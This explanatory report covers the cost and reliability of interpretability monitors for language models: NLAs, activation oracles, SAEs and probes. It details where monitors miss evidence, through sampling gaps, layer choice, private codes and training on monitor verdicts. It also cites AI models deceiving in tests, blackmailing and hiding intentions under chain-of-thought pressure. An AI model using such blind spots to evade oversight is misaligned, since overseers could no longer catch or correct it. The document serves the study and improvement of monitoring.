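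For comparison, the table includes an oracle from Karvonen and colleagues, SAEs from *SAEPO* (2026) and *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), and a small add-on from *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) that helps a model describe vectors inserted into it:

| Tool | Target model | Computation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLA, without the warm start | Gemma-3-27B | 576 H100-hours | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
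| Activation oracle | Llama-3.3-70B | 90 H200-hours | Karvonen and colleagues |
| Activation oracle | Qwen3-8B | 10 H100-hours | Karvonen and colleagues |
| Self-description add-on | Models of 70 to 72 billion parameters | 27 to 45 A100-hours | *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* |
| SAE | Qwen3-1.7B, base version | 8.1 GPU-hours | *SAEPO* |
| SAE | Qwen3-1.7B | 116 A100-hours | *Teach the Way It Thinks* |

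These GPUs differ in speed, so only large differences are meaningful. The NLA took about 21 GPU-hours per billion parameters of the target model, while both oracles took about 1.3. Karvonen and colleagues trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights in the oracle. An oracle also learns from known answers, so training it doesn't require writing and scoring eight attempts at each example. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles for Opus 4.6, those first trained only to recover nearby text were often as good as those built from an NLA, and took less computation.

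The two SAE figures differ by a factor of 14 for almost the same target model. The SAE with the higher figure had 64 features for every number in an activation. Training also takes longer with more text. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports about 12 hours on one H100 for an SAE trained on 1.5 billion tokens, and about 3 hours for one trained on 300 million. An SAE usually covers one layer, and *ScopeSAE* (2026) points out that training one for every layer takes more compute as the model gets deeper.

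An SAE's features also need labels. In 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that having a language model explain 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small early model, would cost between $1,300 and $8,500, depending on which model wrote the explanations. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

Probes need very little computation to train. Kramár and colleagues used 3,175 labelled examples for their cyberattack probes. They ran Gemini over the examples, saved the activations from one layer to disk, and trained the probes on hardware much too small to host Gemini. Each run took so little computation that they could train each design 100 times from different random starting points and keep the best result. The labels probably cost more than the computation, since security experts had to collect and classify many of the prompts. A developer can reuse those prompts for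 the next model and recompute only the activations.

### Reusing a tool on the next version

Developers make many versions of a model during training, so the cost of using NLAs depends heavily on whether each version needs its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report "good transfer" between fine-tuned versions but did not study this carefully. They usually train their Claude NLAs from an early fine-tuned version, and these NLAs also seem to work on the original pretrained model and other versions derived from it.

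Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this more carefully. They took the four NLAs released for open-weight models and ran each on 20 lightly fine-tuned versions of its target, each trained to hide a different secret word. They compared the FVE with the original model's, on neutral prompts and on prompts about the secret-word game:

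| Target model | Average change in FVE, neutral prompts | Average change in FVE, prompts about the game |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.091 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.045 | −0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.048 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.075 | −0.309 |

Reusing the original model's NLA after fine-tuning caused almost no loss of accuracy for the three smaller models. Llama's NLA was much less accurate on prompts about the game, where an auditor would most want accuracy. Fine-tuning had shifted Llama's activations the most, and its NLA also lost more accuracy than the others did for a shift of the same size. Even so, its FVE stayed about as high as that of Qwen's NLA on the original Qwen.

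The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B became unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, a version trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code. Many real updates would change a model less than that but more than a light fine-tune, so a developer would need to measure how much worse the NLA performs after each one. An unchanged FVE wouldn't be enough to show that the descriptions are as truthful as before.

An NLA for the original model can also help show what fine-tuning changed. Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompt and had the NLA describe the difference. For three models trained on bad advice, an agent given these descriptions averaged 2.67 on a scale of 1 to 5. An agent using an oracle averaged 3.18, and one that could only question the models averaged 1.80. The highest score, 3.55, came from a method that needs no training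 and analyzes the difference with simpler tools, including the logit lens and steering. A developer who only wants to compare two versions may therefore not need an explainer.

Another way to avoid retraining is to translate one model's activations into another's. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, learned a shared format for the activations of several models. Adding a new model requires only a pair of linear maps, one into the shared format and one out of it, and 10,000 matched positions in ordinary text were enough to fit them.

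The researchers then used the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to describe activations from five other models. A classifier that read only these descriptions correctly sorted the original texts into nine categories 85% to 94% of the time, compared with 95% for descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's own activations. The categories were broad, such as maths and toxicity, so finer details could have been lost without affecting the result. The method also works only for compatible models, and the largest that Kim and colleagues connected had 14.8 billion parameters.

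### Running the tool on a transcript

An NLA writes about 500 tokens to describe one token position, so describing every position in a 50,000-token transcript would take about 25 million tokens. Describing 50 of those positions would take about 25,000.

Qwen2.5-7B is a convenient model for comparing an NLA with a probe. It has 7.6 billion parameters, and each of its activations has 3,584 numbers. A linear probe's weighted sum takes about 7,200 operations. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or about 15 billion here:

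| Task | Approximate operations |
|---|---|
| Score one activation with a linear probe | 7,200 |
| Process one token with the target model | 15 billion |
| Write a 500-token description of one activation | 7.6 trillion |

The NLA needs about 500 times as much computation as the target model used on the same token, and about a billion times as much as the probe. The probe adds about one part in two million to the target's computation.

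More complicated probes can also stay cheap on long texts. An attention probe might seem to need to recompute its weighted average from the start at every new token. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by updating the average as each token arrives. For one head, it is enough to keep two running totals:

Nⱼ = Nⱼ₋₁ + exp(q · hⱼ)(v · hⱼ)

Dⱼ = Dⱼ₋₁ + exp(q · hⱼ)

The current score is Nⱼ / Dⱼ, so the work per token stays the same however long the text gets.

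SAEs also take little enough compute to run on a lot of text. In *SAEPO*, reading features from a 1.7-billion-parameter model and comparing them across its responses added about 1.4% to the time for each reinforcement-learning step. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think SAEs and probes might scale to every token of a production training run, but they consider this infeasible for NLAs.

An activation oracle can take many activations at once. The one in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reads activations from up to 2,048 tokens and answers a single question about them. An NLA would write about a million tokens to describe the same activations one by one. However, the oracle must still process a placeholder for every activation, so it needs about as much computation as a language model of its size reading the text. For one fixed question, a probe is usually the better choice.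 The oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained on narrow tasks could match linear probes fairly consistently but never did significantly better.

Time and money limit an NLA to about 10,000 tokens in practice. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* measured 1,521 generated tokens per second from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that processed 512 texts at once on A100s. At that speed, generating the five million tokens needed to describe a 10,000-token transcript would take about 55 minutes, and describing a 50,000-token transcript would take more than four and a half hours. If speed falls in proportion to model size, as the paper assumes, a 70-billion-parameter verbalizer would need about 8 hours for the shorter transcript and 40 for the longer one.

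More GPUs would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. Someone would also have to make sense of five million tokens of descriptions, in practice by using another language model to search them.

### Reading only some of the tokens

Sampling makes an NLA affordable on long transcripts, but it can miss short passages. If k of a transcript's N tokens would reveal the problem and the auditor reads n random positions, the chance of hitting at least one is approximately

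1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

With 50 samples, an auditor has about a 40% chance of sampling from a 50-token passage in a 5,000-token response. In a 50,000-token transcript, the chance drops to about 5%. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 3,000 samples, or 1.5 million tokens of descriptions.

Sampling is probably part of the reason the NLA missed suspicions that Opus 4.6 had written down in the blackmail test. A larger sample might not have helped, though, because even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens showed no sign of those suspicions. Anyone searching the transcript itself would have found them.

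An auditor can do better by reading activations at positions where the information is likely to be. When Bazzani and Mossing tested models trained to keep a word secret, the word appeared far more often in the NLA's output for the start of the assistant's turn than for any other position. Blasi Núñez and colleagues got their best results from tokens that come before the user's message. Activations at those tokens don't depend on later text, so they are the same whatever the user asks, and an auditor needs to read them only once for each model.

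That saving applies to things a model learned in training, not to what it was representing when it deleted a file 40,000 tokens into a task. For the latter, an investigator's best guide is the transcript, which shows where the suspicious action happened and which activations to read first.

### Averaging over a window

Instead of skipping tokens, an auditor can average the activations in a window and have the NLA describe the average. Bazzani and Mossing scale each activation to length 1 and then take the mean over w tokens ending at token t:

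h̄(t) = (1/w) Σᵢ h(t − i) / ‖h(t − i)‖, for i = 0 to w − 1

With windows of 64 tokens, a 50,000-token transcript needs 782 descriptions. At 500 tokens each, that is about 391,000 tokens instead of 25 million.

The effect of averaging on accuracy depends on how many tokens carry the information. In a window of 64 tokens, information present at only one makes up a sixty-fourth of the average, so the other tokens can easily obscure it. The average preserves the full strength of information present at all 64, while details that vary from token to token tend to cancel out.

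Bazzani and Mossing found that the NLA recovered secret words less often as the window grew. But when Qwen had invented a fact, wider windows made the descriptions reveal the invention more often, until the window became longer than the invented passage.

Training on averages reduced the loss. The researchers trained an NLA on windows of 4, 16, 64 or 256 tokens in a quarter of its examples and on single tokens in the rest. It recovered secret words and injected concepts from wide windows better than an NLA trained only on single tokens, and did about as well on most tests with single tokens.

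Averaging also obscures timing. In the rigged calculator case, the exact token at which deception appeared was the evidence against its being planned, and an average over 64 tokens could have hidden that timing. An auditor could use wide windows to find a suspicious region and then read its tokens one at a time.

### How rare cases produce false alarms

Even a tool that costs nothing to run can produce more alarms than anyone can check. As an illustration, suppose a tool catches 90% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. A monitor runs it on a million transcripts, of which 10 are bad. An auditor runs the same tool on 100 bad transcripts and 100 good ones:

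| | Monitor | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts flagged | 9 | 90 |
| Good transcripts flagged | About 10,000 | 1 |
| Precision | 0.09% | 98.9% |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. If d is the detection rate, f the false-positive rate and b the share of transcripts that are bad, then

precision = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

The tool's error rates are the same in both columns. Only b has changed, from one in 100,000 to one in two.

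The rates in this example are realistic. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.6% of short attacks and wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. In Bazzani and Mossing's fabrication test, about 1% of honest transcripts produced a false positive. The number of bad transcripts in the example is invented, and a developer will rarely know the true figure.

At five minutes per alarm, a person would need more than 830 hours to check the monitor's 10,009 alarms. Suppose a second stage keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. About 8 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain, which a person could check in 9 hours. Precision would rise to about 7.5%, and the second stage, which takes more compute, would run only on the 1% of traffic that the monitor flagged.

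This calculation assumes that the second stage can filter out the first stage's false alarms, but both stages might flag a security student's homework as an attack. If the second stage cleared only 80% of the false alarms, about 2,000 would remain, and precision would be 0.4%. The second stage also discards, on average, about one of the nine true alarms.

The developer could instead raise the threshold until false alarms become rare, but it is hard to measure whether they are rare enough. For the monitor to raise as many true alarms as false ones, its false-positive rate would have to be about nine in a million. Kramár and colleagues tested their classifiers on 33,132 ordinary short prompts, a large set for this kind of research. Even if a classifier flagged none of them, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate would be about 90 in a million. A developer would need at least ten times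 as many harmless examples to show that the monitor met the target.

### What cheaper computing would change

Cheaper computing would lower the cost of training an NLA for every major version of a model. It would also let auditors read whole transcripts instead of samples, and let monitors send more cases to a strong language model. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, describing every token would cost about half as much as running the target model does today.

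At the new price, the NLA would still cost 500 times as much as running the target. A developer serving more traffic with larger models could find an NLA just as unaffordable as before. To lower that ratio, the NLA would have to write shorter descriptions, use a smaller verbalizer or cover more tokens at a time. Each token in a 500-token description also depends on the ones before it, so the description takes time to write and could still arrive too late to stop a reply.

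Labels and human judgement would also remain expensive. Language models can do some of the labelling and checking, and could do more if computing were cheaper. But people still have to decide what counts as misuse, check that the automatic labels are right, and take responsibility for shutting down an agent or banning a customer.

Running the tool on more tokens can also produce more false alarms. With one independent error per 1,000 descriptions, taking 50 samples would falsely flag about 5% of harmless transcripts, and taking the 3,000 samples needed to find a short passage reliably would falsely flag about 95%. Reading every token of a harmless 50,000-token transcript would produce about 50 false flags, so the developer would need a stricter rule for raising an alarm, such as requiring several flags close together. That rule could miss a warning that appears at only one token.

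## Whether a tool that was checked once stays accurate

Auditors can test each finding on the model and transcript it came from. When an NLA's output suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 had taken an English-speaking user for a Russian, the researchers tested this by changing the prompt and then searching the model's training data. Nobody does this for every alarm a standing monitor raises, let alone every transcript it lets through. Its operators rely on error rates measured earlier, on other inputs and perhaps on an older version of the model.

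A spam filter's measured error rates also go out of date, and people still find spam filters useful. The two sides disagree about how quickly this happens with interpretability tools and whether the operators would notice.

### New inputs

Developers often have few real examples of what they want to catch, so they train probes on synthetic ones. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of probe this way to detect conversations that might lead to significant harm, then tested them on varied real-world data. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the same job, with about a millionth of the computation.

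In Google's tests on Gemini, by contrast, a linear probe that caught most short attacks missed nearly all of those inside very long prompts. Both studies tested probes on unfamiliar inputs, but Google's changed the length of the text rather than its source. A probe that stays accurate under one kind of change may fail under another, and developers can't test for changes nobody has thought of.

Some tests also use inputs that are less new than they look. In cross-validation, researchers train a probe on part of a dataset, test it on the rest, and repeat with different parts. If the dataset contains ten versions of one scenario, the probe will probably be trained on some and tested on others, so it can score well by recognising the scenario. *What happens when a collusion probe only finds a thin signal* raises this possibility for a collusion probe. Keeping all versions of a scenario in the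 same part would give a more realistic score.

A monitor's precision can also fall while its error rates stay the same, because precision depends on how common bad sessions are. If one session in 100 is bad, a monitor that catches 90% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones has a precision of about 48%. If the developer then improves the model so that only one session in 1,000 is bad, the monitor's precision drops to about 8%. The people who check the alarms may then stop taking them seriously.

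### New versions of the model

A probe's weights are fitted to one version of the target model. If an update shifts an activation from h to h + δ, the probe's score becomes

w · (h + δ) + b = (w · h + b) + w · δ

so the score changes by w · δ. The toy probe described earlier had weights (1, 0.5, −2) and gave one activation a score of 1, or a probability of 0.73. A shift of (−1, 0, 0.5) lowers that score by 2 and the probability to 0.27, which could be enough to miss an attack. A shift of (1, 0, 0.5) is exactly as large but leaves the score unchanged. The size of an update therefore doesn't tell the developer whether the probe still works.

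This is easy to check if the developer has kept the labelled examples. The developer can run them through the new model, and retraining the probe takes little compute. Checking an explainer is harder, because an unchanged FVE doesn't show that the explainer's claims are as accurate as before.

Monitors that read text have a similar problem. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied models' ability to solve problems without a chain of thought and their ability to control what their chain of thought contains. Either ability could make a model harder to monitor. Base models that are better at predicting text, and models with certain changes to their architecture, reason better without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI calls these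 abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their chains of thought.

### The layer and the length of training

In the auditing game, an NLA trained at a layer just before the middle of the model revealed the hidden motive, while NLAs trained at a layer two thirds of the way through did not. A developer who had tested NLAs at only one of those depths would have misjudged what they can do.

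Bazzani and Mossing found a similar effect with a single NLA trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. When they injected a concept into the model at layer 12, the NLA mentioned the concept more reliably when reading activations from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24. The next model may have a different number of layers or represent the same concept at a different depth, so the best layer for one model may not be the best for another. An NLA that reads many layers at once reduces this risk.

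Further training can also change an explainer's output. Across 12 training runs, Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs got worse at some auditing tasks after the first 100 steps, but kept getting better at revealing secret words and injected concepts for most of training.

No single stopping point was therefore best for everything, and the declines did not show up in the reconstruction reward. Bazzani and Mossing point out that a verbalizer could earn this reward by repeating the text that produced the activation, in which case an auditor would learn nothing new. They recommend testing NLAs on a wide range of tasks. A developer who trains an approved explainer for longer would have to run those tests again.

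### When the verbalizer and reconstructor share a private code

The verbalizer is rewarded when the reconstructor can decode its text, whether or not a person could. Because the two are trained together, they could come to use ordinary words with different meanings. For example, the verbalizer might write "penalised" in place of "rewarded" and vice versa, and the reconstructor might learn to swap them back. The reconstructions would be just as accurate, but an auditor reading the text would conclude the opposite of the truth.

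Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can rule this out. Let π be any consistent relabelling that turns each description z into a different one, π(z), and let the new reconstructor AR′ undo the relabelling before it does anything else. Then

AR′(π(z)) = AR(π⁻¹(π(z))) = AR(z)

The rebuilt activation is the same, so every score based on it is the same too.

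Paraphrasing the Claude NLAs' descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this loss did not grow during training. Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences or removing their contradictions lowered the FVE much more, but those edits also remove information, so the larger drop is poor evidence that the descriptions contain a code.

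These tests are good at detecting signals hidden in exact wording or bullet-point order, but less suited to detecting words that have swapped meanings. A French translation of "penalised" keeps the word's ordinary meaning, so a reconstructor that had learned the swap might apply it to the French word too.

Denamganaï tried a different test, using the NLAs that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each of about 95 real conversations per model, a language model wrote a short true account of the conversation, then changed one or two of its claims to make false versions. Various readers ranked the accounts using the NLA's description, the activation or the transcript. One reader was the NLA's own reconstructor, which turned the description and each account into activations and compared them.

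If an NLA has a private code, its own reconstructor should do better at this task than one that never trained with its verbalizer. For Qwen, a reconstructor from another family of NLAs did just as well. For Gemma, the NLA's own reconstructor did better when given the original wording of the true account. So only the Gemma NLA showed signs of a private code.

However, the code does not explain the larger problem, which is that neither NLA's descriptions were much help in choosing the true account. Denamganaï measures this as

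gain = (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

where s is the reader's score, 1 is a perfect ranking, and s₀ is the score when the reader gets mismatched evidence. This corrects for accounts that simply sound true. A reader that scores 0.7 when mismatched evidence gives 0.6 has a gain of 25%.

A language model gained 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when given the NLA's description, compared with 92% to 100% when given the transcript. The descriptions helped much more with identifying which conversation an account was about, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. Using an activation oracle's answer or the logit lens's words instead of the descriptions did not close the gap with the transcript.

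The transcript was bound to do at least as well as the other evidence on this test, because the target model computes the activation from the transcript and the verbalizer writes the description from the activation. Each step can lose information about the conversation but can't add any. The test was therefore an easy case, in which nobody would need an NLA. Denamganaï argues that if an NLA fails here, there is no reason to trust it where the transcript can't settle the matter.

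### Information that never reaches the words

Denamganaï also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which the transcript can't settle. Running the model again without the hint showed whether it had. A linear probe could find this information in the activations of both models, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers could recover little of the information from them.

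The probe's success is evidence against Bazzani and Mossing's suggestion that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt, at least for the models and questions in Denamganaï's study. The activations seem to contain this information even though it does not appear in the text.

There are two likely reasons for this. Describing the hint's influence may do little to help rebuild the activation, in which case a different reward could fix the problem. Or the information may be hard to express in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention the second possibility as one reason their Opus 4.6 NLA improved by only three points on a classification test, saying that even a perfect verbalizer might struggle.

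That NLA's FVE was 0.61, so its descriptions leave 39% of the variance in the activations unexplained. The unexplained part could be unimportant detail, or include something an auditor would want to know. Training a probe for a property requires labelled examples but no verbal description. If an NLA's description doesn't mention an influence, that is only weak evidence that there was none, and it would be a mistake to build a monitor that treats the omission as proof.

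### Training a model on a monitor's verdicts

A developer who has a monitor for bad behaviour may be tempted to use it in training, by lowering the model's reward whenever the monitor raises an alarm. The model can then earn more either by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways the monitor misses. The reward doesn't distinguish between the two. These invented figures show what could happen over 10,000 sessions:

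| | Before training on the alarms | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 100 | 30 |
| Share the monitor catches | 90% | 10% |
| Bad sessions flagged | 90 | 3 |
| Bad sessions missed | 10 | 27 |

The model now misbehaves 70% less often. But the monitor's correct alarms have fallen by 97%, which makes the improvement look larger than it is, and the number of bad sessions that nobody notices has nearly tripled. Anyone relying on tests from before this training would still put the monitor's detection rate at 90%.

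OpenAI found in 2025 that a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought can become less reliable as the model is trained. Its reasoning models often stated that they were going to cheat, and another language model could catch them by reading this. But OpenAI's *Chain of thought monitoring* warns that models trained under strong supervision of their chain of thought can learn to hide their intentions while still misbehaving.

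*CoT Monitoring*, the paper behind that warning, found that including the monitor in the reward could produce more capable and better-aligned agents as long as the optimisation was light. Earlier research on whether reinforcement learning harms monitoring has been inconsistent, according to *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*. There is less evidence about activation probes. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* notes that Google's and Anthropic's probe studies were both about misuse by people, so neither dealt with models that learn to evade probes during reinforcement learning.

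In October 2026, OpenAI said its policy was to monitor its agents without giving them an incentive to obfuscate or evade. The most direct way to do this is to keep the monitor's output out of the reward. People can still use the alarms to find broken tasks or bad training data. Even then, a developer who runs several versions of the training and keeps the model with the fewest alarms is also selecting for models whose bad behavior the monitor misses.

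The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, does not rule out such training. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends protecting the chain of thought as a source of evidence. But it also says that process supervision, which rewards a model for the steps of its reasoning as well as the result, may turn out to be the right approach even if it makes monitoring worse. A developer who chose it would need another way to find out how the model behaves, and would have to test the old monitor again before relying on it.

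### Testing monitors again

OpenAI tests its internal monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic, and has testers try to defeat the system, which is known as red-teaming. Each method makes up for a weakness in the others.

Recorded incidents are real cases in which the developer knows what the monitor should have caught, but there are few of them. If a monitor catches all of 20 incidents, its true detection rate could still be as low as 86%, using a 95% confidence limit and assuming that future incidents will resemble past ones. An incident is also much less useful as a test once developers have used it to improve the monitor.

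A traffic audit covers what the agents are doing now, and it can turn up problems that nobody thought to simulate. But serious problems are rare, so an audit can miss them. If reviewers read n randomly chosen sessions that the monitor passed and find nothing wrong, the 95% upper limit on the share of bad sessions is about 3/n. With 3,000 clean sessions, the limit is 0.1%, which still allows for 1,000 bad sessions per million.

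Simulated cases can fill some of the gap if developers keep them up to date. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* calls for a nearly unlimited supply of agent sessions with reliable labels, from sources that developers can easily refresh as the agents change. One such source is tasks where researchers can be certain whether the agent did what they want to catch.

The tests used to check a tool can also go out of date. Bazzani and Mossing's test of hidden knowledge worked on Qwen3-8B because the model was bad at reporting an author's native language or the period of a text. Claude Opus 4.8 can report these things from the text alone, so the test can't show whether an NLA reveals anything hidden in that model. Researchers would have to find facts that the stronger model represents but can't report.

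A developer that tests its own monitors also has an interest in the result. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and try to verify or falsify the companies' safety claims. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) applies this idea to monitors and lists six claims for evaluators to test. The first three are that the monitors cover every setting in which the company uses its models internally, that they would detect a rogue deployment, and that they can themselves be trusted.

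The Hugging Face intrusion shows why coverage comes first. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitor was not running on the evaluations involved, so its accuracy made no difference. The third claim matters because companies often build monitors from their own internal models, and such a monitor might have the same faults as the agent it checks.

OpenAI has begun to give outside organisations access, and on 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months inside the company, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Among other things, they will assess whether the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert OpenAI's controls would be detectable. METR has already helped to stress-test OpenAI's monitors and has provisionally agreed with OpenAI on another assessment.

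The evaluators' independence has limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the redactions affect what readers can judge. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

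Governments have so far offered advice. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published on 2 December, warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful could get worse as AI develops. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, reports on the institute's tests of leading models before release. It says that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor have weakened since May, some of them faster than the institute expected.

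That is a reason to repeat such tests with every major model, but AISI isn't trying to make them compulsory. According to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI wants to work with developers on good practice, which could later inform formal standards.
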